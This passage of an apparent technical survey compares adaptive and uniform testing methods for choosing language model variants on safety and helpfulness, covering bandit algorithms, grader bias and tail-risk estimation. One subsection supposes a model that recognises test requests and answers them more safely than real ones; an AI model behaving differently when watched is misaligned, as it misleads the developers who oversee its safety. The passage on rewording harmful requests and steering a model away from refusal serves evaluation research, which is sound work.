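If π is 1/2, the prediction is 0.80 and the score is 1, the estimator gives 1.20 when the score is observed and 0.80 when it is missing. The average is 1, the correct value, even though the prediction was too low.

From this, Kim and colleagues derive their central result (Theorem 4.2), that the error of every variant's estimate shrinks roughly like √(h/t), even for variants the trial has almost stopped using. This cannot be true in general, because reusing a result adds no new information. If a variant has a feature of its own, only tests of that variant provide information about that feature. If the variant's standard error is 0.05 after 100 tests, reusing those results a thousand times leaves it at 0.05. PFIwR might test such a variant only in exploration rounds, so the number of tests would grow like log t, far too slowly for the error to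 shrink like 1/√t. A front variant with unlucky early results could then look dominated, get few further tests and stay underrated, while the algorithm's confidence that it was dominated kept rising.

Kim and colleagues support the theorem with a simulation of three variants. They tested all three for 50 rounds and then only the best one. The new estimator's error kept falling for the other two, while a standard estimator's did not. But the standard estimator shrinks its estimates towards zero, and reusing results weakens that shrinkage, which could explain the improvement even if reuse adds no new information.

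### PFIwR's bounds and experiment

The upper bounds for PFIwR depend on Theorem 4.2, so they are doubtful wherever that theorem fails. The first says that, apart from logarithms and a factor for the noise and the size of the weights, the number of evaluations is at most of the order of

the sum over i = 1, …, h of 1/max(Δ₍ᵢ₎, ε)²,

or the length of the start-up phase, if that is longer. This is the same sum over the h smallest gaps as in GEGE's fixed-confidence bound. The weaker bound that Kone and colleagues attribute to PFIwR, of order h/Δ₍₁₎², matches an earlier version of the work, Kim's *Pareto Front Identification with Regret Minimization* (2023), so GEGE's advantage in theory holds only over the earlier version.

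Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With normally distributed noise, any algorithm needs at least

(σ²/3) × log(3q/(4δ)) × the sum above

evaluations, where q is the number of scores. For the six variants of the running example, each with its own feature, this is about 600 for an error risk of 5% and a very small tolerance.

The bound on Pareto regret has two parts. Leaving out the same factor, it is of order

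h³ × log(1/(δΔ₍₁₎)) + (h/Δ*) × log(1/(δΔ*)),

where Δ* is the smallest gap of any dominated variant, and ε replaces either gap if it is larger. The first part comes from the exploration rounds and the second from the rest of the trial. For comparison, they prove that any algorithm that reliably finds the front can have a regret of at least

(√3/8) × (hσ/Δ*) × log(1/(4δ)).

With six features, a gap of 0.06 and an error risk of 5%, this is about 17, the same as Zhong and colleagues' bound for a single score.

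Kim and colleagues describe PFIwR's regret as nearly optimal, but only the second part of the upper bound matches the lower bound. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the first part is larger than the second whenever the gap Δ* is above 1/h², which is about 0.008 with the 11 features needed to describe Plaut's fine-tuned models.

The start-up phase also grows like h³. Its length is at most

8Ch³ × (1 + log(4Ch³√(2h)/(e√δ))),

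where C is a fixed constant. If C were 1 and δ were 5%, this would be about 4,100 rounds with 4 features, 124,000 with 11 and 1.4 million with 23. The algorithm chooses variants for exploration without looking at their scores, so users could get many answers from very unsafe variants. A developer could avoid this by running the start-up phase in-house, as long as the test requests resembled those of real users.

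Kim and colleagues tested PFIwR on SW-LLVM, a set of 1,024 pairs of scores for different compiler settings. They grouped the pairs into 16 clusters of 64 and treated each cluster as an arm. Each test of an arm returned a random pair from its cluster. They compared PFIwR with the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, which does not try to limit regret, at seven tolerances from 0.06 to 0.18 and an error risk of 10%.

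Both algorithms gave a correct answer in all 500 runs. PFIwR had much lower regret and usually needed fewer tests, although the number of tests varied more. This is encouraging, but because of the tolerances, neither algorithm had to settle very close decisions, where the problem with reused results would matter most. The scores were also unrelated to safety, so the experiment cannot show how many harmful answers users would have received.

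### Counting dominated tests

Four tests of E add as much Pareto regret as one test of F. Elahi and colleagues also study *Pareto-violation regret*, which increases by 1 with every test of a dominated variant, however close it is to the front. They use the ordinary definition of dominance, so testing a variant that ties with another on one score and loses to it on the other is a violation, even though the variant's gap is zero. In the EGE-SR run above, Pareto-violation regret is 564, compared with 1,000 for uniform allocation.

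When variants nearly tie, it is hard to avoid testing dominated ones. Elahi and colleagues assume that the tester starts with a prior probability distribution over the possible true scores. They measure how easy it is to tell the possible fronts apart by κ, the average squared difference between the results that competing fronts predict. For example, suppose there are two variants, one with known scores of 0.5, and the only unknown is whether the other's success rate is 0.48 or 0.52. Then κ is 0.0008. They prove that for some problems with this κ, any algorithm will test dominated variants at least 39 times on average in a trial of 1,250 or more tests.

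They propose two kinds of algorithm. Their version of *Thompson sampling* works like Saerens and colleagues' method, except that it always tests a random variant from the first front. For violation regret, it also tests a completely random variant with probability 1/√t in round t. *Information-directed sampling* chooses its tests to make

(expected regret of the next test)² / (expected information from it)

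as small as possible. Its violation regret is at most √(8 × H(S*) × T/κ), where H(S*) is the initial uncertainty about the front, measured as entropy. With six variants and κ = 0.0008, this may be no better than the trivial bound of T until the trial has about 42,000 tests.

In simulations with 10 to 20 arms and 4 to 6 scores, information-directed sampling had the lowest regret on both measures, followed by Thompson sampling and then two older methods. Elahi and colleagues also prove that Thompson sampling for ordinary Pareto regret eventually finds the whole front in the same run, under mild conditions on the prior. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' result because the guaranteed error falls slowly, at best in proportion to 1/√T. In a test with five arms, including the three in the earlier example, the front that Thompson sampling sampled was exactly right in about 98% of the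 first 5,000 rounds.

Violation regret suits a trial in which using any dominated variant is equally objectionable. This is rarely true of language models because many variants are almost identical. Like Pareto regret, violation regret also assigns zero regret to tests of D.

### Hypervolume per unit of cost

In their paper on costs, Xue and colleagues consider a service that keeps answering requests while it looks for the best configuration. They rate each variant by its own hypervolume, measured from zero, divided by its average price. With safety and helpfulness as the two scores, this ratio is safety × helpfulness/price. The regret of a test is how far the tested variant's ratio falls below the highest ratio of any variant.

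Their algorithm, CoHV-UCB, computes an optimistic estimate of each score and a low estimate of the price, then tests the variant with the highest resulting ratio. Its regret grows like log B, where B is the budget, but the constants are large. With equal prices and a budget of a million tests, the theorem's upper bound on the expected number of tests of D is about three million, more than the whole budget.

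Xue and colleagues tested CoHV-UCB on their full sets of GSM8K and PIQA configurations. At the largest budget, it cut regret by 65% on GSM8K and 83% on PIQA compared with uniform allocation. Taking token use into account helped more on PIQA, where the configuration with the largest hypervolume was not the one with the most hypervolume per token.

The next table compares the measures on the running example, with equal prices. Its last column shows how far each variant is below a safety floor of 0.90.

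| Variant | Pareto regret | Violation | Hypervolume shortfall | Distance below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.06 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.24 | 1 | 0.372 | 0.30 |

Under hypervolume, tests of D do count as a loss, but tests of A, the safest variant, count as a larger one. Unequal test costs can make this much worse. If A costs 1 per test and the others cost 0.25, A's ratio is 0.58 and F's is 1.20, so CoHV-UCB would prefer F, the least safe variant, to A. The measure suits a service that can freely trade scores such as accuracy and speed against one another and against cost. It also has a single winner, so a developer who needs the whole front needs another method.

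### Exploring under a safety constraint

A developer who wants to protect users during a trial can instead limit which variants they receive. The strictest rule allows a variant into the trial only when earlier results show with high confidence that it meets the safety floor. With a floor of 0.90 and two standard errors as the threshold, A qualifies after about 43 safety tests and B after 736. C and D never qualify unless their results are misleading, so the trial cannot measure how much more helpful they are. The developer can therefore find only the part of the front above the floor.

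A variant has to be tested outside the trial to qualify for it, because users would otherwise receive the variant before anyone knew whether it was safe. Direct tests of each variant are a better basis for admitting it than a linear model's predictions for untested variants. In the earlier example of overlapping precautions, the model predicted a safety of 0.83 for a variant whose true safety was 0.80, so with a floor of 0.82, the developer would have given users an unsafe variant.

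A looser rule limits the total number of unsafe answers. If B is already in use, 3,000 harmful requests would produce about 240 unsafe answers even without a trial. A developer who accepted 10% more, or 24 extra unsafe answers, could test D in place of B about 109 times. That would give a rough idea of D's scores, but showing that D is more helpful than C takes about 312 tests of each. This rule might be reasonable when an unsafe answer is only mildly harmful, but it would be a bad way to test whether a model helps people build weapons, where a single answer could do great damage.

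Live trials are also a slow way to measure safety, because most users do not send harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, 736 safety tests of B would take about 736,000 requests. In-house, the developer can send 736 harmful prompts directly.

It therefore makes sense to measure safety in-house, where regret does not matter, and to use a live trial only to compare the helpfulness of variants that have passed the safety floor. Ordinary single-score regret is then the right measure for the trial. With a floor of 0.90, only A and B would reach users, and about 123 harmless requests to each would be enough to establish that B is more helpful. With an equal split, users would get about 15 fewer good answers than if B had handled every request, and a low-regret method could avoid roughly half of that loss at most. Regret matters more when many variants pass the floor or the differences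 between them are small, because the trial then has to run much longer.

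## Do safety and helpfulness scores satisfy the theorems' assumptions?

In-house testing fits the pure-exploration setting, but the theorems for that setting require further assumptions. Kone and colleagues assume that each evaluation is an independent draw from the variant's fixed distribution, that the noise is sub-Gaussian, and that the front depends only on the variants' means. They also assume that the average score converges to the true mean, which doesn't allow for a grader's mistakes. Safety tests violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Some violations make the search easier than the bounds suggest, but others can lead an algorithm to return the wrong front with high stated confidence.

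### Rare harms produce little noise

Setting σ to 1/2 is exactly right for a score that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which has the maximum variance of 0.25. It suits helpfulness fairly well, since B's helpfulness score in the running example has a variance of 0.20. It suits safety less well, since A's safety score has a variance of only 0.04, and the mismatch grows as harm becomes rarer.

Suppose two variants give harmful answers to 0.1% and 0.3% of harmful requests. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, telling them apart takes 4 × (the sum of their variances)/0.002² tests of each. If both variances were 0.25, each variant would need 500,000 tests. The true variances are about 0.001 and 0.003, so each needs about 4,000 tests, 125 times fewer.

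The developer cannot get this saving by putting a smaller σ into the bound for EGE. The sub-Gaussian condition requires thin tails, which a score that is nearly always 0 but occasionally 1 does not have. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the smallest σ that meets the condition is 0.27, although the standard deviation is only 0.03. Using this σ improves the bound by a factor of about 3.

A bound that uses the variance directly does much better. Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023), in *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, prove one for finding the best arm on a single score with fixed confidence. If Xᵢ is variant i's score on a test and variant j is better by Δ, the cost of eliminating i is, apart from constants and logarithms,

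Var(Xⱼ − Xᵢ)/Δ² + 1/Δ.

The extra 1/Δ term accounts for scores that are almost always 0. In the example, the two terms are about 1,000 and 500, for a total of 1,500. With variances of 0.25, the first term alone would be 125,000, so the theorem supports a reduction by a factor of about 83.

*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) presents two algorithms that give more tests to arms whose scores vary more. They beat earlier methods in most of the paper's experiments. In safety testing, less safe variants usually have more variable scores. F's safety score has six times the variance of A's, so an algorithm of this kind would start by testing F the most, even though F is the easiest variant to classify.

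A tester who has to estimate the variance also needs to be careful with small counts. If 1,000 tests produce no harmful answer, the estimated variance and the usual standard error are both zero. But a variant with a harm rate of 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. Saad and colleagues guard against this by adding a margin that stays above zero even when the estimated variance is zero. Even 4,000 tests would produce only about 4 harmful answers from one variant and 12 from the other, so exact binomial intervals are safer here than normal approximations.

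### Shared prompts and finite benchmarks

Standard bandit algorithms treat the results of different arms as independent, and *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) points out that they therefore cannot benefit when the results are related. Language model variants usually answer the same prompts, and a request that defeats one variant often defeats another. This violation helps the developer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends looking at the difference between two models on each prompt. Over n shared prompts, the variance of the average difference is

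(Var(X_A) + Var(X_B) − 2 Cov(X_A, X_B))/n.

The covariance is zero if the two variants fail independently. In the running example, A fails on 4% of harmful requests and B on 8%, and showing that A is safer takes 280 tests of each. If B also fails on three-quarters of the requests that A fails on, the correlation is about 0.5, and the same conclusion takes only 146 shared prompts. When the two variances are equal, the fraction of tests saved equals the correlation. Miller reports a saving of one third for an example with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.

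A correlation near 0.5 seems realistic, at least for tests with right and wrong answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model's score, which is half the unpaired variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to 8. Also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Wang did not study safety tests, where the correlation could be quite different.

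EGE suits pairing because it tests every remaining variant equally often in each round, so the developer can give them all the same prompts. With a method that picks one variant at a time, the developer can still give each variant the same list of prompts in the same order. Pairing does not help with a safety floor, because each variant is compared with a fixed number rather than with another variant.

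Saad and colleagues extend this idea with an algorithm that keeps testing a variant for some time after ruling it out, because comparing a close relative with it may rule out that relative in the fewest evaluations. Two fine-tunes that fail on almost the same prompts are easy to compare with each other, even if both are hard to compare with the best variant. Their theorem does not cover Pareto fronts or fixed budgets.

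Dependence between prompts, unlike dependence between variants, makes the results less reliable. Suppose a developer writes 50 harmful requests and rewords each in 20 ways. If results for rewordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 tests carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The remedy is to treat each group of related prompts as a unit, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does by resampling whole questions. That paper also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A developer who planned with such figures would need roughly three to six times as many evaluations.

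A benchmark can also run out of prompts. In the EGE-SR run with T = 3,000, every variant gets 256 evaluations in the first round, and A and B get 768 each by the end. If the developer measured helpfulness with HumanEval, which has 164 problems, they would have to start repeating problems before the first round ended. Repeating problems averages out the randomness in a variant's answers, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which problems happen to be in the benchmark.

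How much this matters depends on how the model's chance of success varies across problems. Miller considers a case where that chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One third of the variance then comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the answers. 768 evaluations on 164 problems would give about the same precision as 345 evaluations that each use a new problem, and further repeats could never raise that equivalent above 492. Removing the randomness from the answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their merging experiments, would make this worse. In a true-or-false version of this case, all the variance would then come from the choice of questions, and 164 problems could never give more precision than 164 evaluations on new problems. The developer can avoid this by writing or buying more prompts, if suitable ones exist.

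### When the mean is the wrong target

EGE and its relatives rank variants by their average scores, which is usually what a developer wants for helpfulness. But a safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to release) may depend instead on the worst requests or the rarest answers.

Suppose variant Y gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, whatever the request. Variant Z always gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 and never to any other. Both have a mean safety of 0.999, so a bandit algorithm ranks them equally. But anyone who finds a request that triggers Z's harmful answer can get one every time, and anyone who sends Y the same request 1,000 times will probably get at least one.

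In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, first with a single answer per request (always taking the most likely next word) and then with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

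| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, nothing separates Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, but a gap of ten points opens up after 10,000.

Nobody could afford 10,000 answers to every request for every variant. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, sample answers from that version, and correct for the difference. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version produce answer x, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk for a request is

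the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the sampled answers.

For example, suppose that harmful answers make up 10% of the unsafe version's output but only 0.01% of the original's. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each is given a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate of the original's rate is 50/(1,000 × 500), or 0.01%. With 500 samples from the original model, the developer would see no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

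If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights will dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore tune how strongly they shift the activations, how much they blend the two versions, and after how many words they switch back to the original. They report that the method needs only 5% of the samples that direct sampling does. It requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has. They tested it only on small models and single requests, with an automatic judge of harm.

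They also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk. To predict the worst case among n new requests, Angell and colleagues use

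1 − (the share of requests with risk at or below τ)ⁿ,

which is the chance that at least one of them has a risk above τ. If one request in 1,000 is that risky, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new requests. Their predictions from 30% of the reworded requests matched the other 70% well.

A developer who wants to keep using EGE can often include the tail in the score. One evaluation could consist of ten answers to the same request, with a score of 1 only if all ten are safe. The theorems then apply to the mean of this new score, though each evaluation requires ten times as many answers. The choice of tail still matters. On the ten-answer score, Y fails on 1% of requests and Z on 0.1%, so Z looks safer. But Y is far safer when measured by the risk on the worst single request, which is 0.1% for Y and 100% for Z. The developer has to choose which measure to use. Scoring each kind of harm separately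 would prevent a good average from hiding one bad category, but it would also make the front larger.

### Graders that make mistakes

More evaluations do not correct an automatic grader's errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the resulting bias. If a variant's true safety is θ, and the grader recognizes a share q₁ of safe answers and a share q₀ of unsafe ones, its measured safety converges to

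θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀).

When q₁ and q₀ are the same for every variant, all measured differences in safety are multiplied by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. As long as J is positive, the order of the variants and the front stay the same. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini missed 13 of the 112 answers that human graders judged unsafe and wrongly flagged 1 of the 88 they judged safe, which makes J about 0.87. With that J, A's lead over B would shrink from 0.04 to 0.035, and the developer would need about 390 tests of each variant to confirm it instead of 280. A safety floor is more vulnerable to grader errors, because whether a variant meets it depends on the variant's safety level and not only on its rank.

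*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its grader tended to make the opposite mistake, counting safe answers as unsafe. False alarms are an especially big problem when harm is rare. Suppose a grader with GPT-4o-mini's error rates, including a false alarm on 1.1% of safe answers, is used to compare the earlier variants with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.3%. More than 90% of the answers it flags from the safer variant are then harmless, and the developer needs about 34,000 tests of each variant instead of 4,000. People could remove the false alarms by checking every flagged answer, since the grader would flag only about 50 per variant in 4,000 tests.

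The estimated front can be wrong when the grader's accuracy differs between variants. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 answers in several styles, and human annotators confirmed that the rewriting didn't change whether the answers were harmful. HarmBench's safety judge missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten to read like stories. It wrongly flagged 22% of the safe answers in their original form and 14% in the story style. If A wrote plainly and B wrote like a storyteller, this judge would put A's safety at about 0.75 and B's at 0.82. Since B is also more helpful, it would appear to dominate A, and EGE would drop A, the safest variant, from the front. A larger budget would make that mistake more certain. The error rates come from 50 harmful and 50 safe answers, but the other judges' error rates also changed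 with style, some of them much less.

A grader may also favor answers from models in its own family. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe and GPT-4o rated 18% as safe, while both rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's answers as safe. This is weak evidence, because the whole comparison used only 150 answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the answers, though the study covered only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. A panel of judges is not a reliable solution, because *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that extra votes help much less when the judges make the same mistakes.

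Human labels can correct the bias, but the developer has to collect them from the right variants. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates q₁ and q₀ from a set of human-labeled answers and then reverses the formula:

corrected safety = (measured safety + q₀ − 1)/J.

Estimating q₁ and q₀ once and using them for every variant can make a comparison less accurate than the raw scores. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared estimates put it 33 points behind. PPI++, which uses human labels for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. This was three times the true difference because the judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's answers.

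Collecting 100 human labels for each of 200 variants would take 20,000 labels, which could cost more than all the other tests. It makes more sense to label answers only from variants that may be on the front, and to remove a variant in an early round only if its apparent gap is larger than any plausible grader bias. For a safety floor, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small human-labeled set to calculate how low the measured failure rate must be for a developer to conclude that the true rate is acceptable. If labels are very scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) shows that assuming limits on the judge's error rates makes the estimates more precise but introduces a small bias.

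### Variants that behave differently in tests

The theorems assume that a variant behaves the same way throughout the search, and the developer needs it to behave that way after release too. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety varied with whether models answered multiple-choice questions or wrote freely.

A model that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be with real users. Suppose a variant is safe on 90% of real harmful requests, but recognizes half of the test requests as tests and answers all of those safely. Its measured safety will be 95%. If B never recognizes a test and scores 92%, the first variant will look safer even though B is safer with real users. An adaptive search would then favor the first variant for spotting tests, and neither pairing nor a perfect grader would reveal the problem. Test requests that closely resemble real ones should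 reduce the problem, but the developer cannot be sure that they eliminate it.

Changes during the search are easier to handle. EGE combines scores from all rounds, so updating a variant or its grader partway through would mix scores that are not comparable. The developer can freeze both, or retest one reference variant in every round to detect a change.

The table also includes linearity, which only methods such as GEGE need, and the assumption that each evaluation returns every score.

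| Assumption | Status in safety testing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise has σ = 1/2 | Far too pessimistic for rare harms, about right for helpfulness | Use the variance, with exact intervals for small counts |
| Variants' results are independent | False with shared prompts, which helps comparisons but not floors | Analyze differences on the same prompts |
| Every prompt is a fresh draw | False for small benchmarks and reworded prompts; hurts | Add new prompts and treat related ones as a unit |
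| The mean is what matters | Often false for safety; hurts | Build the tail into the score, or use importance sampling |
| Scores are unbiased | False with automatic graders; can reverse comparisons | Collect human labels from every serious contender |
| Behavior is stable | Doubtful if variants can recognize tests; can reverse comparisons | Freeze versions and use realistic prompts, a partial remedy |
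| Scores are linear in the settings | Approximate at best; can reverse comparisons | Add interactions, or test close contenders directly |
| Each evaluation returns every score | Usually false, which often saves money | Buy safety and helpfulness tests separately |

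## When does adaptive allocation beat testing every variant equally?

Uniform allocation is easy to run and to explain to an outside reviewer, so a developer needs a good reason to use anything more complicated. Adaptive methods can save many evaluations when most variants are easy to place on or off the Pareto front and a few are hard, but they save few evaluations when all the variants are equally hard to place.

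### What the gaps predict

Suppose nine variants are evenly spaced on a straight line from (0.55, 0.95) to (0.95, 0.55), where the first number is safety and the second is helpfulness. All nine are on the front, because each step along the line adds 0.05 to safety and takes 0.05 from helpfulness. Each variant has a gap of 0.05, so H is 9/0.05², or 3,600. With 17 evenly spaced variants between the same endpoints, the gap is 0.025 and H is 27,200.

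When all gaps are equal, H2 equals H, and so does K/Δ₍₁₎², which measures difficulty for uniform allocation. The budget in EGE-SR's bound is also proportional to L, which is 2.3 for nine variants and 2.9 for 17. By these bounds, EGE-SR therefore needs more than twice as many evaluations as uniform allocation on this line. The table adds two cases with unequal gaps.

| Variants | Uniform allocation (K/Δ₍₁₎²) | EGE-SR (L × H2) | Uniform ÷ EGE-SR |
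|---|---|---|---|
| 9, evenly spaced on the line | 3,600 | 8,400 | 0.4 |
| 17, evenly spaced on the line | 27,200 | 80,000 | 0.3 |
| 9 on the line, two of them only 0.01 apart | 90,000 | 46,600 | 1.9 |
| 9 evenly spaced on the line, plus 91 poor ones with gaps of 0.25 | 40,000 | 16,900 | 2.4 |

If k of the K variants share the smallest gap and the rest are much easier, elimination has the better bound when k is below K/L. With 100 variants, that means at most 21 hard ones.

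These conclusions follow from the bounds, which are only a rough guide to practice. In Kone and colleagues' test with 22 variants and equal gaps, EGE-SR did much better than uniform allocation. One likely reason is that EGE-SR removes the variant that looks easiest to classify, and chance makes some variants look easier than others even when the true gaps are equal. Those early decisions will mostly be right. Each removal can also make the remaining variants easier to classify by taking away a close neighbor.

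Mistakes also matter less when the variants are evenly spaced along a line. By the same normal approximation, uniform allocation needs about 10,000 evaluations to find the exact front of the nine variants with a 5% error rate, and about 90,000 for the 17. But leaving out one variant from the middle of the 17 lowers the hypervolume by only 0.0006. A developer would do better here to accept a front that is correct within some tolerance than to look for a cleverer way to allocate tests.

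### Trade-off lines and mixed pools

Plaut's fine-tuned models come close to the unfavorable case. Plaut tested them on ToolEmu, where a model carries out requests using simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. One is to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but it doesn't include the new dose. Before Plaut's safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. Afterward, it asked for the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

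Plaut compared each fine-tuned model with the model it came from. The more safety a model gained, the more helpfulness it lost, and a straight line fit this relationship with R² = 0.77. No training sequence clearly improved both scores. Training on both goals at once produced another point on the same line, even though the training data included responses that scored well on both.

This doesn't prove that a safer model must be less helpful. GPT-5.1, which Plaut did not train, scored well on both. Plaut also had only 2,093 to 3,580 pairs of good and bad responses for training on both goals at once, compared with more than 10,000 for each goal alone.

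Three of the five training sequences produced models near the safe end of the line. Safety training followed by helpfulness training kept 84% of the gain in safety, and helpfulness training followed by safety training gave almost the same scores as safety training alone. Because these models are bunched together, a few gaps are very small, as in the table's third row, so elimination could still help a little.

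In the same study, Plaut also scored 28 models without training them further, including several versions of Qwen 3 and GPT-5. In this mixed pool, by contrast, safer models tended to be more helpful. The correlation between the two scores was about 0.4 when Qwen 3 32B was the grader and 0.5 when GPT-5 mini was. Only four of the 28 models were on the front according to Qwen's grades, and only two according to GPT-5 mini's.

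If GPT-5 mini's average grades were the true means, four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini itself and a version of Qwen 3 32B) would account for about 91% of H. More than half of the models would have gaps at least 20 times the smallest. K/Δ₍₁₎² would be 70,000 and L × H2 about 17,100, so the bounds favor elimination by a factor of about four. With Qwen's grades, the two figures would be 70,000 and about 19,000.

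The averages are not reliable enough to show which models are truly on the front. GPT-5 is the only model on the front for both graders. Each average comes from 144 tasks, and the smallest gap is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. Most gaps are much larger, so the general pattern of a few models on or near the front and many clearly behind it is more reliable.

The difference between the two pools probably comes from general ability. A more capable model can often find a response that is both safe and useful, whereas fine-tunes of one model have similar abilities and differ mainly in how cautious they are. The scores for different settings of a single model should therefore fall roughly along a line. A pool with several base models or many failed training runs should contain more variants that are clearly worse than another on both scores. In Plaut's study, Phi 4 beat the other three source models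 on both scores with both graders. If similar training shifts all four models by similar amounts, many fine-tunes of the other three would be easy to eliminate.

The developer does not have to know in advance which kind of pool it is. The first round of EGE-SR tests every variant equally and uses about 1/L of the budget, which is 43% for nine variants and 21% for 100. The results roughly show the gaps. If the gaps all look similar, the developer can continue with uniform allocation without having wasted any evaluations.

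### GENPSI against uniform testing

Li and colleagues also compared GENPSI with uniform testing in their news-summary experiments. Llama 3 wrote 200 candidate prompts for each of two article collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers removed irrelevant prompts by hand and sampled 100 from the rest, then drew smaller pools of 50 and 30. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B wrote the summaries. The quality score was ROUGE-L, and the brevity score was 1 for summaries below a lower length limit, 0 for those above an upper limit, and between 0 and 1 for the rest.

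They ran each method 20 times at each of four budgets. They also evaluated every prompt exhaustively to find the true front. The table gives the average hypervolume for the pools of 100 prompts, at budgets that average 5 and 10 evaluations per prompt.

| Articles and model | Uniform, 10 | EGE, 5 | EGE, 10 | EGE with a neural network, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Gemma | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
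| XSum, Llama | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.161 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Gemma | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.175 | 0.172 |

With ten evaluations per prompt, EGE's hypervolume was only 4 to 8% higher than uniform testing's. The saving in evaluations looks larger, because EGE with five evaluations per prompt did at least as well as uniform testing with ten in all four cases. The advantage was less consistent in the smaller pools and at the smallest budget. EGE scored below uniform testing in five of the 48 combinations of articles, model, pool size and budget, and the neural network version did so in four.

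(The paper's text describes one table of results as coming from XSum with Gemma, while the caption says CNN/DailyMail with Llama 3. The caption is right, because the numbers match the full results in the appendix.)

Hypervolume can stay high even when an answer misses part of the front, especially when the reference point is zero on both scores, as it was here. In the running example, the full front has a hypervolume of 0.796 measured from zero, and an answer that leaves out C still scores 0.784. That is almost 99% of the maximum, even though the answer is wrong by the all-or-nothing standard of the EGE theorems. Li and colleagues report that with 100 prompts and eight or ten evaluations of each, the elimination methods recovered about 90% of the true front's hypervolume and uniform testing a little over 80%. Those figures do not show how often either found the exact front.

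Stricter measures can show larger differences between methods. In the GENSEC experiments, which scored over-long summaries as zero, uniform testing did far worse than elimination. CoPSI's lead over uniform testing was small at the smallest budgets, and VB-EGE saved the most comparisons in the arena with the most models, which fits the prediction from the gaps.

None of the studies described here ran a front-identification algorithm on language model variants scored for harm and helpfulness. Li and colleagues used quality and brevity, and Xue and colleagues used accuracy and speed in the CoPSI experiments. For an inexpensive first test, researchers could record the results of many variants on many harmful and harmless requests, then compare the algorithms on random draws from those results, as Xue and colleagues did with mathematics questions.

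### Finding the best model on one score

There is more evidence about adaptive testing for a single score, much of it from very large pools. A common starting point is UCB-E, Audibert and colleagues' version of UCB for finding the best model. It always tests the model with the highest value of

average score + √(a/n),

where n is the number of tests the model has had and a sets how much the algorithm explores. A poor model soon falls behind and gets few further tests.

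*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) adds predictions to UCB-E. Its algorithm, PULSE, represents each model and each question as a short vector and converts their dot product into a probability that the model will answer correctly. It learns the question vectors from the results of older models, so a few answers from a new model are enough to predict the rest.

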